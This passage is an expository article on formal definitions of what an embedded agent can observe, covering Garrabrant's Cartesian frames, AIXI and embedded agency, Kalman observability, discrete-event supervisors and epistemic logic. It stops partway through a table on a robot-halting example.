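# Formal definitions of what an agent inside its world can observe

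## What counts as observing, and what changes when the observer is part of the world?

An agent observes a fact when it receives information about it that can guide the agent's actions. Control theory, logic, decision theory and physics each define observation mathematically, or come close to doing so. These definitions mostly agree for an agent that watches the world from outside. They differ for an embedded agent, one that the theorist models as part of the world it observes and acts on.

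*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives a small example that is enough to set up the vocabulary. The weather is rain or sun, and an agent leaves the house with or without an umbrella. If the agent cannot see the weather before it goes, it has two options, to carry the umbrella or to leave it behind. If it can look out of the window first, it has four options.

| Policy | What happens in rain | What happens in sun |
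|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation it might face. With two possible signals and two possible acts, there are 2 × 2 = 4 policies, and in general *n* signals and *k* acts give *k*ⁿ policies. "Carry only in rain" is a conditional policy, since it matches "always carry" if it rains and "never carry" if it does not.

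The table contains four different outcomes. Each is a possible world, meaning one complete way things could go at a chosen level of detail. An event is a set of possible worlds. Rain, for instance, contains the two worlds in which it rains, one with the umbrella and one without. A question such as "what is the weather?" corresponds to a partition, which divides the possible worlds into non-overlapping parts, one for each answer. The weather partition puts the two rain worlds in one part and the two sun worlds in the other. The umbrella partition instead groups the four worlds by whether the agent carries the umbrella. A third partition separates the worlds in which the umbrella matches the weather from those in which it does not, and Garrabrant remarks that carrying is no more the agent's "basic" choice than matching is. If the agent chooses between matching and mismatching, then "always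 carry" becomes the conditional policy of matching in rain and mismatching in sun.

One partition is finer than another, or refines it, if it separates every pair of worlds that the other separates. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) treats a partition as an ability to tell worlds apart, so a finer partition is a greater ability. Asking about the weather and the umbrella together gives the common refinement of the two partitions, which here puts each world in its own part.

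The worlds can also be too coarse. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a set of worlds that records whether Amy has a sandwich or spaghetti for lunch but not the colour of her socks. A more detailed set would split the sandwich world into one with red socks and one with yellow. A single world in the coarse set is then an event in the finer one. The four umbrella worlds likewise leave out details, including what went on in the agent's head at the window, which will matter later.

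### Four questions in one word

We can ask whether the signals that reach an agent settle a fact, as the view from a window settles whether it is raining. The answer depends on the signals and how the world produces them, not on whether the agent draws the conclusion. A traveller who hears her platform announced and then forgets the number has still received signals that settle where her train leaves from.

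But she no longer knows it, because nothing in her now depends on whether it is platform 4 or platform 9. So it is a separate question whether the agent's own state distinguishes the worlds where the fact holds from those where it does not. The agent's record is the part of its physical state that carries what it has learned, such as a memory in a brain or a number in a computer's register.

A record can also come too late to be of use. Someone who left her umbrella at home and sees the rain from the bus knows that it is raining, but her choice at the door could not depend on the rain. Garrabrant replaces the usual inputs in a model of an agent with what the agent can condition its choices on. This dependence need not run through a record that the agent carries. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) describes a reader, Alice, who folds the corner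 of the page where she stops instead of remembering its number. Nothing in Alice needs to hold the page number while the book is closed, yet where she starts the next evening depends on where she stopped.

An agent's choice can also affect the fact to be observed. What the agent carries has no effect on whether it rains, but it does determine whether the agent has an umbrella. The agent can feel the handle in its hand, so its signals are enough to tell whether it has an umbrella, and its record contains the answer. Yet no agent can follow the policy of carrying an umbrella exactly when it carries none. In his work on factored sets, Garrabrant therefore requires, as one of two conditions for observing a fact, that the agent's choice cannot affect whether the fact holds.

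For the umbrella agent at its window, the answer to all four questions about the rain is yes, which is why one word usually covers them all. When the curtain is drawn, the agent's signals no longer reveal whether it is raining, its record no longer tracks the rain, and its choice cannot depend on the rain. But the weather still doesn't depend on whether the agent takes the umbrella. A fact can be independent of an agent's choice even when the agent has no access to it, so independence is better thought of as a condition on the fact than as a kind of access.

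### The agent outside its world

The agreement in the umbrella case depends largely on a model of agents that much of the theory assumes. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) gives a clean version, in which an agent and an environment take turns. In cycle *k*, the agent's policy computes an action from the whole history of earlier actions and perceptions. The environment then returns a perception that depends on that history and the new action. Hutter draws the pair as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One shared tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries perceptions back. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read. The umbrella case takes two cycles. In the first, the agent takes an idle action and perceives either "rain" or "sun". In the second, it makes its choice.

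AIXI, the agent that Hutter builds on this model, does not know what environment it faces. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those that short programs can generate, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It is an idealisation that no computer could run, but what it observes is clear, because observations arrive only on the input tape. The agent keeps the whole history, its policy can be any function of that history, and no later action can rewrite a symbol that has already arrived. Given exact definitions, one can use these facts to prove that the four questions have the same answer.

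Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Its actions adapt to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. They mention the usual comparison with a person playing a video game, who does not think the game is simulating him.

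Demski and Garrabrant (2019) organise *Embedded Agency*, the essay that gave embedded agency its name, around the same comparison, using two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, he can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and change herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these features are intertwined and do not divide the subject neatly.

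Alexei can learn from what he observes by starting with all the games he might be playing and crossing off those that the screen contradicts. Emmy can't do this, because she is too small to hold even one fully detailed description of a world that contains her. Alexei can also compare what each button would do, whereas Emmy's action is itself a fact about the world she is modelling, and only one of the actions she compares will ever happen.

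Dividing the world into agent and environment can still be useful. Garrabrant keeps the division in his own later theory, but as a way of looking at a world that isn't itself divided, and as an approximation that suits some purposes better than others. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), the standard theory of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from reward, still relies on the division. The paper instead proposes an agent that predicts its own actions along with its perceptions, and so has to be uncertain about itself in the same way it is uncertain about everything else.

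Researchers disagree about how far to go in that direction. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes about as far as possible. In its model, the environment computes the agent, which is just the contents of one of the environment's tapes. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can explain much about intelligence. They view more favorably a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses include environments as powerful as the agent itself. Their objection has some force for observation too, because it is hard to say who is observing if a theory has no boundary around the agent.

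### What embedding takes away

The separated picture builds in five assumptions about observation, and an embedded agent cannot count on any of them.

1. The sensor and the memory lie outside the world. A driver who loses her memory in a car crash is a plain counterexample, and it is one that Orseau and Ring use in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, where they study AIXI-like agents whose memories the environment can rewrite. Such an agent can sometimes catch a forgery, by finding in its memory an action that it would never have taken. But an environment can also cut the memory back again and again and leave only histories that look right. In one construction the environment keeps putting the agent back into the same memory state and pays only when the agent departs from what it did in that state before. An agent that follows a fixed rule repeats itself and earns nothing, for ever. With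 two actions available, an agent that tosses a coin is paid half the time. Memory can leak outwards as well, as it does with Alice's folded page. Martin and colleagues trained simple learning programs to find a goal on a grid of 13 × 13 cells. A program with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path marked on the ground collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path to see. The marked path did some of the work that extra capacity would otherwise have had to do, so a theorist who looks for the record only inside the agent may miss part of it.

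2. The choice does not affect the fact observed. Ringing the doorbell to find out whether a neighbour is asleep is a poor method, since it wakes him. Demski and Garrabrant have a harsher case, in which a cartographer must map the final route of a road while the builders, who will see the map, mean to build so as to prove it wrong. More care with the surveying will not help. An agent may not even be able to think without interfering, because, as Orseau and Ring point out, any computation by an embedded agent changes the environment that carries it out.

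3. Nothing else in the world responds to the agent's policy. The rain does not care what the agent would have done in sunshine, but people often care about exactly that sort of thing. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an interviewer who is hiring a security guard and is an excellent judge of character. An applicant who would steal if he could get away with it loses the job, although he has stolen nothing, because the interviewer reacts to the whole policy, including the parts of it that never come into play. Something similar happens among agents that resemble one another. If two copies of a program face the same decision, then, as Meulemans and colleagues stress, what one of them decides is evidence about what the other will decide. The agent's own choice has become a source of information about the world, which no input channel delivered.

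4. One level of description serves throughout. A pupil who works out a sum and a pupil who makes a lucky guess hand in the same answer, and they differ only if the teacher also notes how long each of them took. Garrabrant, in *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020), builds a small model on this point. A machine has to say whether a number is prime, and working it out makes the machine hot, while blurting out an answer does not. If the description leaves out the heat, the machine can do just what a blurter of "prime" would do when the number is prime, and just what a blurter of "not prime" would do when it is not. Once the description includes the heat, no available option achieves this, since checking the number always leaves a trace. Whether the machine can make its choice depend on primality, in this strict sense, therefore varies with how much detail the theorist puts into the worlds. The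 statistician Leonard Savage had met a relative of the problem in decision theory, as Garrabrant and colleagues recall: what guarantees that the best act in a simplified description is still the best in a fuller one?

5. The fact is not about the agent itself. Nobody can take a note of the moment at which she falls asleep, because the note-taking stops at that moment. Predictions raise a sharper version of the difficulty. Suppose that someone always does the opposite of whatever anyone tells her she will do. Then, Demski and Garrabrant observe, a predictor can be accurate about her only by keeping the prediction to itself. The fact may be entirely definite, and other people may know it, but no signal can bring it to her while it stays true. Even a cooperative agent runs out of room in the end, since a model of itself in every detail would have to be as big as the whole agent.

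## How does control theory define observability?

Control theory is the study of how to steer a system, such as a car or a chemical reactor, with the help of measurements. Engineers can rarely measure everything that matters, so they need to know whether the things they can measure determine the rest. Rudolf Kalman formalized this question in 1960, and engineers still use his answer. His answer covers only the signals, and doesn't address whether the observer has room to store a record of them, which becomes important when the observer is part of the system.

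### Kalman's definition

The state of a system is the smallest set of numbers one must specify now to predict its later behaviour. An input is a quantity somebody can change from outside, and an output is a quantity somebody can measure directly. Kalman gives the example of a car in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. Its inputs are the accelerator and the steering wheel, and its outputs might be the speed, which the speedometer shows, or the position, which the driver can see.

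Two equations describe a linear system whose laws stay the same over time:

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*

*y* = *Cx*

Here *x* is the state (a list of *n* numbers), *u* is the input, and *y* is the output. The matrix *A* determines how the state changes without input, *B* determines how the input affects the state, and *C* determines what the observer sees of the state. The observer knows all three matrices and the input, but not the initial state. The system is observable if no two initial states produce the same outputs under the same input.

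If the input is zero, the output at the start is *Cx*, its rate of change is *CAx*, the rate of change of that rate is *CA*²*x*, and so on. Each gives the observer a linear equation for the unknown state *x*. The equations after *CA*ⁿ⁻¹*x* add no information, because they are combinations of the earlier ones. The observer can therefore solve for *x* exactly when the matrix made by stacking *C*, *CA*, ..., *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ has rank *n*, meaning it has *n* independent rows.

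If the rank is less than *n*, some non-zero states satisfy *Cx* = *CAx* = ... = *CA*ⁿ⁻¹*x* = 0. Together with zero, they form the unobservable subspace. A system that starts in one of these states always gives the same output as one that starts at zero. Two states produce the same output exactly when their difference lies in the unobservable subspace. The outputs therefore partition the states, and the system is observable when each part contains a single state.

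Kalman's own wording was slightly different. He applied the word "observable" to questions about the state, such as "what is the position?" or "what is the position plus twice the velocity?". A linear question of this kind is observable if measurements over a finite time determine its answer, whatever the state is. The whole system is completely observable if every such question is. This wording is more useful in one respect, because it can describe an observer who has full access to some facts about a system and none to others.

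The test returns only yes or no, and real measurements contain noise. To measure how observable a system is, engineers use a matrix called the observability Gramian. According to IEEE's *Observability*, its small eigenvalues correspond to nearly unobservable parts of the state.

### A moving cart

The state of a cart on a straight track can be its position and velocity. Position changes at a rate equal to the velocity, so the first row of *A* is (0, 1). Only a push changes the velocity, so the second row is (0, 0).

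| What the observer measures | *C* | *CA* | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Velocity | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |

An observer who watches the cart's position can work out its velocity from how fast the position changes. With only a speedometer, the observer can work out how far the cart has travelled since the start, but not where it started. The unobservable subspace consists of the states (*p*, 0), so two carts with the same velocity at different places on the track will always show the same reading.

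Observability guarantees only that the outputs determine the system's state. Kalman also showed how to compute that state. His observer runs an exact copy of the system's dynamics, compares the copy's predicted output with the measured output, and uses the difference to correct the copy. For a single output sampled at regular intervals, the right correction brings the copy into exact agreement with the system after at most *n* measurements. The copy then serves as the observer's record of the system. An agent much smaller than the world it lives in can't run such a copy, although an engineer with a computer outside the system usually can.

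### Observable and controllable at once

Kalman defined observability as the dual of controllability. A system is controllable if, from every initial state, some input brings it to the zero state in a finite time. The test is whether the columns *B*, *AB*, ..., *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B* have rank *n*, the same rank required in the test for observability. Transposing the matrices, which swaps their rows and columns, turns either test into the other. Kalman's Principle of Duality states that every linear system has a dual, in which inputs and outputs trade places and time runs backwards, and that a system is observable exactly when its dual is controllable. A theorem about controllability therefore gives a corresponding theorem about observability.

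Duality relates the controllability of one system to the observability of another, and a single system can have both properties. For example, a cart with a motor and a position sensor is both controllable and observable. In Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the two words have other meanings, and no event can be both controllable and observable except in degenerate cases.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, shows that one can always choose coordinates that sort the state variables into four groups, according to whether they are controllable and whether they are observable. He illustrates this with an electrical network that contains an inductor and a capacitor of matched sizes. The sum of the magnetic flux in the inductor and the charge on the capacitor responds to the voltage that the experimenter applies, but does not affect the current she measures. The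 difference between the flux and the charge affects the current, but does not respond to the voltage. If the network starts at rest, the current is proportional to the voltage, as in an ordinary resistor, so applying a voltage and measuring the current cannot reveal that the network contains anything else.

The example illustrates a general theorem that the response of a system starting at rest depends only on the variables that are both controllable and observable. Experiments on inputs and outputs can identify only that part of the system. A minimal model, one with the fewest state variables that reproduce the response, is therefore entirely controllable and observable. The real system can contain other variables, such as the flux and the charge in the example, but a modeller who has only the inputs and outputs has no reason to include them.

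### When the inputs matter

The definition of observability includes the input *u*, but the test for linear systems does not use it. The output of such a system is the sum of a term that depends on the initial state and a term that depends on the input. An observer who knows the input can calculate the second term and subtract it, so pushing the cart reveals no more about its initial state than leaving it alone. Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, point out that in any system whose output is this kind of sum, if one input distinguishes two states, every input does.

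She does have to know the input. Suppose she reads the cart's position once a second and somebody else may be pushing it. A fast cart that nobody touches can give the same readings as a slow cart that gets a shove, so she cannot recover the initial velocity.

In nonlinear systems, even a known input can affect whether an observer can tell two states apart. Suppose the observer doesn't know the mass of the cart, and count the mass as a third state variable. If she never pushes the cart, its mass doesn't affect how it moves, so she can't tell a heavy cart from a light one. A single push of known strength would let her tell them apart. The input no longer drops out, because its effect depends on the unknown mass. Hermann and Krener call two states indistinguishable only if *every* admissible input produces the same outputs from both. By their definition the cart's mass is observable, even for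 an observer who will never push it. An agent in such a system has to act to find out, and which facts it learns will depend on its policy. IEEE mentions a practical case in orbit estimation, where the geometry of the trajectory determines whether measurements of range and bearing are enough.

The observer may also have to take the system far from its starting state to tell two states apart, so Hermann and Krener add weaker and more local versions of the definition. A system is *locally weakly* observable if, roughly, the observer can tell each state from its near neighbours at once, without taking the system far away. A convenient test for this version is to differentiate the outputs along the motions that the available inputs produce and count the independent directions that result. For linear systems, this reduces to the rank of *C*, *CA*, ..., *CA*ⁿ⁻¹, and all the versions are equivalent.

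A system can pass the test even if an observer cannot distinguish all of its states. Hermann and Krener give the example of a single number *x* that the input can raise or lower, while the observer sees only cos *x* and sin *x*. This is like watching a mark on the rim of a wheel. The observer can follow every small turn, and the system passes the test, but she cannot tell whether the wheel began one full turn further on, because adding 2π to *x* changes neither output. If the wheel winds a cable, that difference could matter because each full turn changes how much cable is wound.

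### Experiments that use up the evidence

An observer may have to choose which question to answer if different questions require different inputs. Edward Moore described this problem in 1956 for sequential machines, which have finitely many states and move from one to another as they receive symbols. His best-known example has four states.

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
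|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The experimenter knows this table and has one copy of the machine. It shows the output 0, so it must be in state 1, 2 or 3. If she enters 0, a machine that began in state 1 will show 1 and a machine that began in state 2 will show 0, so she can tell those two apart. But machines that began in states 1 and 3 will both be in state 4, and no later input can tell them apart. If she enters 1, she can tell state 1 from state 3, but machines that began in states 1 and 2 will be in the same state.

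Every pair of states therefore has an experiment that separates them, but no single experiment separates all the pairs. *Automata* likens this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which one cannot measure both the position and the velocity of an electron exactly. The likeness is limited because Moore's machine is classical, and a second copy in the same initial state would solve the problem, since the experimenter could enter 0 into one and 1 into the other. She also still knows the machine's current state. If she enters 1 and sees 0, she knows that it is now in state 3. She has only lost information about which state it started in, which matters less to someone who just has to decide what to do next.

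Linear systems do not have this problem. When two copies of a linear system receive the same input, the difference between their states evolves according to *A* alone, so whether two states merge does not depend on the input.

In both settings the initial state is fixed before the observer acts, and no later choice can change it. Control theory therefore does not need a separate condition that the observer's choice must not affect the observed fact, whereas Garrabrant's definition for factored sets does. Such a condition would not be enough to protect the observer anyway, because in Moore's machine her choice destroys her evidence for the fact without changing the fact.

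### An observer inside the network

*Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) mentions that physicists have used Moore's experiments to discuss how perceiving a system from inside differs from perceiving it from outside. But Moore's experimenter and Kalman's engineer are both outside the systems they observe. Networks offer a simple way to put the observer inside the system.

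Imagine three nodes in a line. Each holds one number, and each number drifts towards those of its neighbours, at a rate equal to the sum of the differences. Write the numbers as *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. An end node sees nothing but its own value, so *C* = (1, 0, 0), and the three rows of the test are

(1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0), (2, −3, 1).

These are independent, so the rank is 3 and the end node's value over time determines the whole state. Suppose the nodes start at 4, 1 and 7. The end node's value is 4 and initially falls at a rate of 3, so its neighbour's value is 4 − 3 = 1. The second derivative of the end node's value is 12, which must equal 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + *x*₃, so the far node's value is 12 − 8 + 3 = 7.

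For the middle node, *C* = (0, 1, 0), and the rows are

(0, 1, 0), (1, −2, 1), (−3, 6, −3).

The third row is −3 times the second, so the rank is only 2. The unobservable subspace consists of the multiples of (1, 0, −1). In this pattern the two ends have equal and opposite effects on the middle node, and these effects keep cancelling as the pattern fades. If the nodes hold 5, 3 and 1, the middle node stays at 3, as it would if all three held 3. Measuring the middle node over time determines the sum of the two end values but not their difference. It reveals less about the network than measuring an end node does, even though the middle node has twice as many neighbours.

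*On the reachability and observability of path and cycle graphs* (2011) examines when the values at a few nodes determine the state of a whole line or ring. *Observability of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Relative Measurements* (2024) studies networks in which the observer measures a single "anchor" node. Each network has characteristic patterns that fade at their own rates, and the paper shows that if two independent patterns share a rate, no single node is enough to recover the state, because some mixture of the two always cancels out at that node. Adding a link between the two ends of the three-node line produces this situation. In the resulting triangle, measurements at the node that previously determined the whole state no longer show which of its two neighbours holds which value. Different rates don't guarantee that a given node is enough, though. The patterns in the original line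 all fade at different rates, but measuring the middle node still doesn't determine the state, because of where that node sits.

Because neighbours influence each other equally, *A* is its own transpose. Duality then means that the whole state can be recovered from observations at a node if and only if an outside input at that node could steer the whole state. Observations at the middle node cannot reveal a difference between the ends, and an input there cannot create one. Full control from one node may be rare. *On the reachability and observability of path and cycle graphs* mentions earlier simulations in which it was "unlikely" for a network of this type.

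Being part of the system does not make the end node's signals less informative. The node's value influences its neighbours, but that value is known, so the calculation can account for the influence. The calculation above also needs two rates of change, or else several readings taken at different times, and the node in this model consists of one number. It cannot store the earlier readings or the values inferred for the other nodes. The state of the network can therefore be determined from the signals that pass through the node over time, but not from the node's own state at any one moment. A theorist can add a memory, but the memory is then part of the system too, and the three-number model no longer describes the whole system.

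### Histories that look alike

Control theorists call a system that changes in separate steps, as when a part arrives or a door closes, a discrete-event system. A history is a string of events, and a supervisor can see some kinds of event and can prevent some kinds. *P*(*s*) is the history *s* with the events that the supervisor cannot see deleted. Two histories *s* and *s*′ look alike to the supervisor if *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s*′). Ritsuka and Rudie (2021) explain in *Do What You Know* that a supervisor has to make the same decision after histories that look alike, since it has no basis for deciding differently.

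That limit applies to every supervisor. *On observability of discrete-event systems* (Lin and Wonham, 1988) works out when a supervisor can still enforce a specification, which is a set of permitted histories. Suppose two permitted histories look the same to the supervisor, and the same preventable event could come next in both. The specification is observable if, in every such case, it permits the event after both histories or after neither, so the supervisor never has to make different decisions after histories it can't tell apart.

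Unlike Kalman's definition, this one depends on the agent's task. With its curtain closed, the umbrella agent cannot tell the histories "rain" and "sun" apart. The specification is observable if the agent's instructions are to carry the umbrella whatever the weather, but not if they are to carry it in rain and leave it behind in sun.

Now suppose the instructions require the umbrella in rain and allow either choice in sun. This specification is not observable, because leaving without the umbrella is permitted after the sunny history and forbidden after the rainy one. The agent can still comply by always carrying the umbrella, but it then gives up a choice that the instructions allow. In larger systems, there can be several ways to tighten a specification until it becomes observable, none of which is the least restrictive. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal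 Sublanguages* (2013) avoids this problem by imposing a stronger condition, under which a least restrictive version always exists.

Kalman's observability depends only on the system and its outputs. Lin and Wonham's also depends on what the supervisor has to achieve and which events it can prevent, so it is relative to a task. It is closer to a test of whether an agent can make its choice depend on a fact when it needs to than to a test of whether signals settle the fact. The two ideas still have a common form. *On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes Lin and Wonham's observability as a special case of distinguishability, which starts from a list of pairs of states that the observer must be able to tell apart. If the list contains every pair, the observer must identify the current state exactly, which is close to Kalman's requirement. The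 observer has less to distinguish if the list contains only the pairs that call for conflicting decisions.

Cui and colleagues give the example of a station that sends messages to a robot, but only when its detections guarantee that the robot is in a region with a signal. The station detects the robot when it crosses a bridge or passes a red checkpoint, but not when it passes a blue one. After the station detects the robot at a red checkpoint and then at a bridge, the robot could be in either of two regions, only one of which has a signal, so the station has to wait. On one route the robot then passes another red checkpoint, and the station can safely send. If both regions had a signal, the station could have sent without waiting, even though its detections would not have shown which region the robot was in.

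A task can also reduce how much a supervisor must remember. *On Preserving Observation Properties of the Reduced Supervisor in Discrete-Event Systems* (2017) studies supervisors made smaller by merging "control consistent" states, which are roughly those that never require conflicting decisions. Such a supervisor can discard any distinction that doesn't affect its decisions, whereas Kalman's observer has to carry a copy of everything it observes. This considerably reduces what an agent with limited memory has to store.

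Checking whether a specification is observable is not hard for a single supervisor. Lecture notes by Schmidt give a method that follows two histories that look the same to the supervisor side by side and searches for a point where they call for different decisions. The computation grows with the size of the plant times the square of the size of the specification. *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems* (2022) instead considers several observers that each see different events and report to a common rule, which must then decide whether the history belongs to a given set. In this setting, no algorithm can determine in every case whether suitable observers and a suitable rule exist. The paper also proves that the corresponding problems of diagnosing faults and controlling the system are equivalent to this one. For supervisors with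 different views, Ritsuka and Rudie translate the conditions for success into statements about what each supervisor knows.

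## How does epistemic logic define what an agent knows?

In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation where the agent could be in its present state. This gives an exact meaning to statements about what a supervisor knows. The definition concerns the agent's present state, whereas Kalman's concerns the signals that reach an observer over time. Which states an agent could be in depends on how the world works, including, for an embedded agent, how the agent itself behaves.

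### Runs and local states

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) sets out the standard framework, called interpreted systems. At every moment each agent has a local state, and the environment has a state that covers everything else of interest. Together these make up the global state. A run is one complete history, which gives the global state at times 0, 1, 2 and so on. A system is the set of all runs that could happen, and a point is a run together with a time. An agent knows a fact at a point if the fact is true at every point of the system where the agent has the same local state.

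In their running example, a sender tries to pass a bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a line that can lose any message. The sender transmits the bit in every round until an acknowledgement arrives. Once the receiver has the bit, it sends an acknowledgement in every round for ever. The receiver's local state is blank, 0 or 1. The sender's local state records the bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived.

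The sender's bit is 1 at every point where the receiver's local state is 1, so a receiver in that state knows the bit. When an acknowledgement arrives, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. But the receiver never knows whether an acknowledgement got through, because if the sender goes quiet, it may have stopped sending, or the line may have lost the sender's messages. The sender could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then it would not know whether that message had arrived.

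By this definition, the traveller who forgot her platform number no longer knows it. The end node in the three-node network doesn't know the values of the other two nodes either, although its signals over time determine them.

### Partitions, introspection and memory

Economists usually define knowledge with partitions, following Robert Aumann. As Wolpert (2017) summarises the idea in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, each agent has a partition of the possible worlds, and it knows an event in a given world if the event contains the whole part that world belongs to. Grouping together all the points at which an agent has the same local state produces such a partition. In Wolpert's summary a world is a whole history of the universe, whereas here it is a point, which is a history at a particular time. An agent can therefore move from one part to another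 during a run, and so can learn and forget.

Several principles follow from the partition. Whatever an agent knows is true, because the actual point is in the agent's part. If an agent knows a fact, it knows that it knows it (positive introspection), and if it doesn't know a fact, it knows that it doesn't (negative introspection). Both hold because what an agent knows depends only on its local state, which is the same throughout the part. When the curtain is drawn, the umbrella agent knows that it doesn't know whether it is raining, even if it has never considered the matter. Logicians call the system with these principles S5.

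Some true statements are impossible for a particular agent to know. Fagin and colleagues imagine telling a database "*p* is true and you don't know it". The statement can be true when the database receives it, but it becomes false once the database learns *p*. The database can't know the whole statement in any local state, because knowing *p* would make "you don't know it" false.

The definitions so far allow an agent to forget. Fagin and colleagues say an agent has perfect recall if its current local state always determines the sequence of local states it has passed through, leaving out immediate repetitions. An agent that goes from state A to state B and back to A doesn't have perfect recall, because this sequence is different each time it is in A. The sender and receiver do have perfect recall even though neither counts its messages, because their local states never included a count that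 they could forget.

An agent can receive signals that settle a fact and still not know it. Perfect recall prevents much of this, provided that the signals enter the local state when they arrive. Hutter's agent has perfect recall by construction, because it keeps its whole history. Perfect recall requires at least as many local states as there are lists to tell apart, which over a long period can be more than any physical memory could hold. An agent with perfect recall keeps its knowledge of a fact that, once true, stays true, but it can still lose knowledge of facts that change. Somebody who knows that it is noon will not know it an hour later, and somebody who knows that she hasn't heard the election result will stop knowing that when she hears it.

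### Knowledge built from sight

A local state can be anything, so the framework doesn't specify how an agent's local state comes to carry information. *Knowledge and Control* (van der Hoek, Troquard and Wooldridge, 2011) starts from what agents see. A world assigns true or false to each variable in a finite list. Each agent sees some of the variables and controls some of them, and exactly one agent controls each variable. Two worlds look alike to an agent if they agree on all the variables it sees. So, for any variable *p*, an agent knows *p* exactly when *p* is true and the agent sees *p*.

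In one of their examples, agent 1 sees and controls *p*, while agent 2 controls *q* and sees both variables. Suppose that *p* means the lamp in agent 1's room is on, and *q* means the lamp in agent 2's room is on. Agent 1 knows that it can make the lamps differ, since one of its own lamp's two settings would do so. But whichever setting it chooses, it won't know that they differ, because it can't see the other lamp. The umbrella agent behind its curtain is in the same position, because one of its two acts matches the weather but it can't tell which.

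Agent 1 both sees and controls its own lamp. Van der Hoek and colleagues remark that it will often make sense to assume that agents see whatever they control, but they don't require it. For example, someone who works a switch for a light in another room controls the light without seeing it. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames don't allow an agent to both see and control the same thing, except in degenerate cases. Observation there has to guide the agent's choice, and seeing the lamp's state cannot guide the choice that determined it.

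Herzig (2015), in *Knowledge and action*, points out two limitations of this logic. First, all the agents know who sees what, know that the others know it, and so on without end. Second, an agent that knows "*p* or *q*" must know *p* or know *q*. If it saw neither variable, it couldn't tell its world from one in which both were false. The logic therefore can't describe a well-known puzzle in which a father tells a group of children that at least one of them has a muddy forehead. A child who sees that all the others are clean then knows that she is muddy, without seeing her own forehead.

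Herzig, Lorini, Maffre and Schwarzentruber remove the first limitation by treating "agent *i* sees the value of *p*" as a basic statement whose truth value other agents may or may not see. Agent *i* then knows that agent *j* knows *p* exactly when *p* is true, both agents see *p*, and *i* sees that *j* sees *p*.

Introspection is no longer guaranteed. In one world, *p* is true and the agent sees it; in another, *p* is false and the agent sees nothing. In the second world the agent can't rule out the first, but in the first it can rule out the second. Indistinguishability is therefore not symmetric, so it doesn't partition the worlds. Herzig restores the partition by requiring, among other things, that every agent sees which facts it sees.

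Herzig handles the father's announcement by adding a set of worlds that are still possible. The announcement removes the world in which every child is clean, so a child can gain knowledge even though nobody's view changes.

Actions can also change who sees what. *A poor man's epistemic logic based on propositional assignment and higher-order observation* includes programs that change both the facts and their visibility, and applies them to gossip. When one friend phones another to share a secret, the call makes it true that the second friend sees the secret. Herzig reports that six friends with one secret each need eight calls before everyone knows every secret. In Herzig, Lorini and colleagues' *Epistemic Boolean Games Based on a Logic of Visibility and Control*, players act by changing facts about who sees what. For instance, two players might share the goal that either both learn the other's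 secret or neither does.

### What a local state reveals

Although an embedded agent's local state is part of the world, the agent always knows that state, trivially, because the points it cannot tell apart are by definition those where its local state is the same. The agent may not know what the state shows about everything else.

Some of Orseau and Ring's environments can rewrite an agent's memories. Suppose that in some runs it rained and the agent remembers rain, while in others the environment forged the same memory on a dry day. The agent knows that it has the memory, but because the memory also occurs after dry days, it doesn't know that it rained, even in the runs where the memory is genuine. In this framework, the possibility of forgery can therefore keep an agent from knowing something true, although no forgery can give it false knowledge.

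An agent with the same local state can know different things in different systems. Fagin and colleagues describe a database that receives true statements one at a time, and its local state is the list so far. If the first statement is *q*, the list alone doesn't determine whether *p* is true. But if there is a convention that the first statement will be *p* whenever *p* is true, the same list shows that *p* is false.

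An agent's own policy can have this effect too. Fagin and colleagues describe a robot on a track with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. It starts at 0, and from time to time the environment moves it forward one step, until it halts. Its sensor reading is within one of its true position, and its local state is just the current reading. Its instruction is "halt if you know that you are at position 2, 3 or 4". Two policies comply.

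| Reading | Possible positions if the robot halts only on 3 | Possible positions if the robot halts on 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4 or 5 | 3 or 4 |
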